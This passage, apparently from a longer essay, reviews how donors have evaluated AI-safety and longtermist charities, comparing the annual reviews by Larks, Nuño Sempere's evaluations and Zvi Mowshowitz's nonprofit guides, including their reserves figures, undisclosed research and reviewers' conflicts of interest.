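| 80,000 Hours | $3.6 million | $6.6 million | 1.8 |
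| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 |
| AI Safety Support (coaching for newcomers) | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 |

Larks was sceptical of charities that asked for money to hold much more than about 18 months of reserves, arguing that large reserves free an organization from having to convince donors that it is good. A strict 18-month limit would have cut the target of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser from $6 million to $2 million.

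The figures came from the organizations themselves. The faulty software that 80,000 Hours used to estimate its reserves in 2021 may have affected the number it gave Larks, and an outsider could not have noticed.

### Research that reviewers could not read

MIRI's policy of not publishing most of its research was awkward for Larks, a reviewer who mainly counted papers. Larks thought there were strong arguments for the policy but described a dilemma for donors. Charlatans can take advantage of donors who fund anyone claiming to do important secret work, but if donors refuse to fund such work, researchers have a financial reason to publish ideas that may be dangerous.

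Larks gave MIRI's private research programme little credit, so MIRI's announcement in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed hardly changed Larks's opinion of the organization. Donors who had relied on Soares's reassurances had more to reconsider. Larks's approach would have undervalued MIRI if the private research had gone well, but it did not require outsiders to guess how that research was going.

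Even MIRI's published mathematics was hard to evaluate. Larks wrote in 2018 that appreciating it took considerable faith in MIRI's long-term vision. But an outsider could still compare the papers with MIRI's stated plans. In 2016, MIRI had announced that it would do more work close to mainstream machine learning, which Larks considered a mistake. Two years later, after looking at MIRI's publications, Larks concluded that its direction had changed less than the announcement suggested.

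### What the annual reviews left out

Some of the most useful information in Larks's reviews was information that organizations had little reason to advertise. In 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute could not share its finances, apparently because Oxford had banned it from fundraising. Larks did not know why, and warned that the lack of disclosure made the institute very difficult to assess as a place to donate.

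In the same review, Larks reported that Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy's grant ended, and that most of OpenAI's safety team had left in December 2020, many of them to found Anthropic. Larks wrote that the reasons they gave did not fully make sense. A donor would have learned more about what had become of Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI from Larks than from the funder's own reviews.

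Larks routinely asked whether anyone important had joined or left, and found organizations much more willing to discuss arrivals than departures. In 2021 Larks also asked each organization which other one it would most like to see funded, something organizations seldom tell readers when asking for donations. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants mostly to individuals working on risks from AI. Some of those who chose it may have hoped for a grant, though Larks thought any one organization's share would be too small to matter much. Larks also warned that the question favoured well-known groups.

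### Trying to put numbers on impact

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Nuño Sempere, 2021) is a rare attempt to find out what happened to past grants, using public information on two of the fund's early rounds. Sempere chose these grants because they had passed a fairly high bar and formed a clearly defined group. He did not contact the grantees, which reduced the work and tested how much an outsider could learn alone.

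Sempere later counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in his evaluations of 24 grants. If each mistake concerned a different grant, he made an error on about a third of them. In a similar exercise, he found significant errors in at least three of his evaluations of ten prize-winning forum posts. Few reviewers publish their own error rates, and Sempere's suggest that donors should treat a quick outside review as a reason to ask questions rather than as a final judgment.

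Eight days after the follow-up, Sempere published a more ambitious test, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). He looked at groups that try to improve the long-term future, often by making human extinction less likely, and mostly skipped those Larks already covered. For each organization, he asked the questions someone would have to answer to estimate its impact as a number, and answered as many as he could.

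He did not get as far as producing estimates that could rank the organizations the way GiveWell ranks health charities. That would still have required him to quantify everything he was unsure of and convert very different kinds of work into a common unit. 80,000 Hours had tried to do both, using donor dollars as the unit, but its estimates had remained extremely uncertain.

Sempere's evaluations were informative even without a ranking. He suggested that many researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were not really focused on the long-term future, and Larks had the same impression. In the comments, Sempere described his advice to organizations as mostly a sanity check. For example, he thought a British parliamentary group for future generations should expand, but doubted that the idea would be new to the people running it.

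### Mowshowitz's guides

Mowshowitz's guides cover more organizations than Larks did, but in less depth. He wrote them after helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays outside recommenders to assess applications. *The Big Nonprofits Post* drew on the fund's 2024 round. The latest edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), added the 2025 round and some groups that had not applied.

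He rated his confidence in each organization as high, medium or low rather than ranking them, and estimated how much money each could use. He warned that he had not had time for serious investigations and had relied heavily on rules of thumb. This left some inconsistencies. For example, he rated his confidence in the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how governments could pause AI development, as medium, but wrote in the same entry that he had lowered it to low.

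The reviewer often relied on information that readers could not check. He wrote that the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, had helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but the project had asked him to keep the details confidential. He included a group in Cape Town because one person he trusted had recommended it. Private evidence can be better than anything in an annual report, but donors who rely on it have to trust the reviewer instead of the organization.

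The 2025 guide also covered some research that had moved out of MIRI. MIRI had dissolved its team working on the mathematical foundations of agents. Kosoy and Appel, who had developed infra-Bayesianism, were now raising money through a separate group, so donors could still support that work directly.

Mowshowitz's guide contains no bad reviews. He left out, without naming them, organizations he thought would be a poor use of extra money or would not be helped by his honest opinion. He also offered to remove any organization that asked. He left out others because he had not heard of them or had run out of time, so readers can infer almost nothing from an organization's absence. Larks preferred to ignore most weak research and admitted to being "somewhat selfishly conflict-averse". Like the organizations themselves, both reviewers therefore leave out some of the criticism a donor would most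 want to read.

### Friends, grantees and board members

Mowshowitz disclosed several connections with organizations he recommended.

| Entry in the 2025 guide | Mowshowitz's connection | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balsa Research | He leads it | High |
| His own blog | He writes it | High |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick | Writes on LessWrong; sits on the board of CFAR, its former parent; old friends on the staff | High |
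| CFAR | Board member | High |
| Good Ancestor Foundation (disaster preparedness) | Helps to arrange funding for his work | High |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Has recommended grants for it three times | High |
| Manifund | Can direct some of its grants | Medium |

High ratings are common in the guide, and meant that he knew enough to be confident the organization was a good choice. He knows most about the places where he works, serves on the board or has friends. Those connections also give him reasons to be generous, and readers cannot tell how much a high rating reflects his knowledge and how much his generosity.

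He sits on CFAR's board and rated its need for funds as high, which in his scheme meant that it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. In CFAR's December 2025 appeal, its director said it needed about $200,000, which would put it in his lowest category. He may have been thinking of what CFAR could do if it grew.

In earlier years Larks was strict about conflicts of interest and criticized others for being lax. By 2021 Larks had so many conflicts that some had to stay secret, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organization in the review. The warning was honest but gave readers no way to adjust for any particular conflict. Larks also donated to charities, and had put up matching money for at least one despite considering such matches somewhat dishonest.

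Connections between organizations in a small field are difficult even to describe correctly. Larks once wrote that the people who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund made up the board of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. This mattered because BERI received a lot of money through the fund's grant rounds. Someone from BERI replied that the claim was "not strictly true". The fund's website listed two advisers, Andrew Critch and a colleague named Eric, while BERI's board consisted of Critch and two others, one of whom had replaced Eric that year. The person who replied had never helped evaluate the fund's grants and said that doing so would be a major conflict of interest.

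The correction was fair, but Larks had not been far wrong. Both advisers had been on BERI's board until that year, and Critch, who also co-founded CFAR, was still on it. The reply thanked Larks warmly for the review and called the mistake an easy one to make. A co-founder of Ought, another organization in the field, also replied to Larks, explaining how its research tool Elicit related to AI safety. One advantage of publishing reviews is that people with the facts can correct them in front of donors.

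Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticized these close ties from outside, arguing that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Mowshowitz noted that most of the money in his first round as a recommender, in 2021, had gone to organizations that openly identified with effective altruism. He thought the fund had run its process unusually well, but accepted that people who distrust the movement could find the result horrifying. Running the process fairly does not solve the problem if applicants, recommenders and reviewers all come from the same circle.

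Mowshowitz also doubts that more scrutiny is always good. He argues that applying for money and having to justify one's existence badly distort people's work, and that donors should reward past achievements without making organizations prove themselves again every year. He writes from experience, since anonymous donors support him with essentially no conditions. His argument is strongest for people whose past work donors can judge, so it would not have helped anyone decide whether MIRI's secret research deserved another year of funding.

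### Why there are so few reviewers

In July, Eevee (2023) asked in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* why nobody evaluated these charities the way GiveWell evaluates global health charities. Larks answered that the reviews had come to require a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews got many upvotes on the forum, but so did posts that took far less effort, and there was little other feedback.

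Other replies suggested that the audience was small because most of the money came from a few large funders with their own staff, and that people capable of evaluating the organizations preferred to make grants or work in the field themselves. One commenter under Eevee's question doubted that the effort would be worthwhile, because a project can make progress without bringing the larger problem any closer to a solution. The same difficulty applies to everything Larks and Mowshowitz wrote, since they could see whether a paper was good or a group had well-placed supporters, but not whether the danger from AI would have been greater without that paper or group. Mowshowitz acknowledged this when he reviewed the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, writing that it was hard to know how much credit anyone in particular deserved for the government's new interest in advanced AI.

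Larks's reviews have no direct successor. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* surveys lines of research instead of charities, and refers prospective donors to specialist funds and programmes such as Manifund and MATS. On December 1, 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he had no time to update his guide for that giving season. He offered a shorter account of his top picks, placed after Balsa's fundraising letter.
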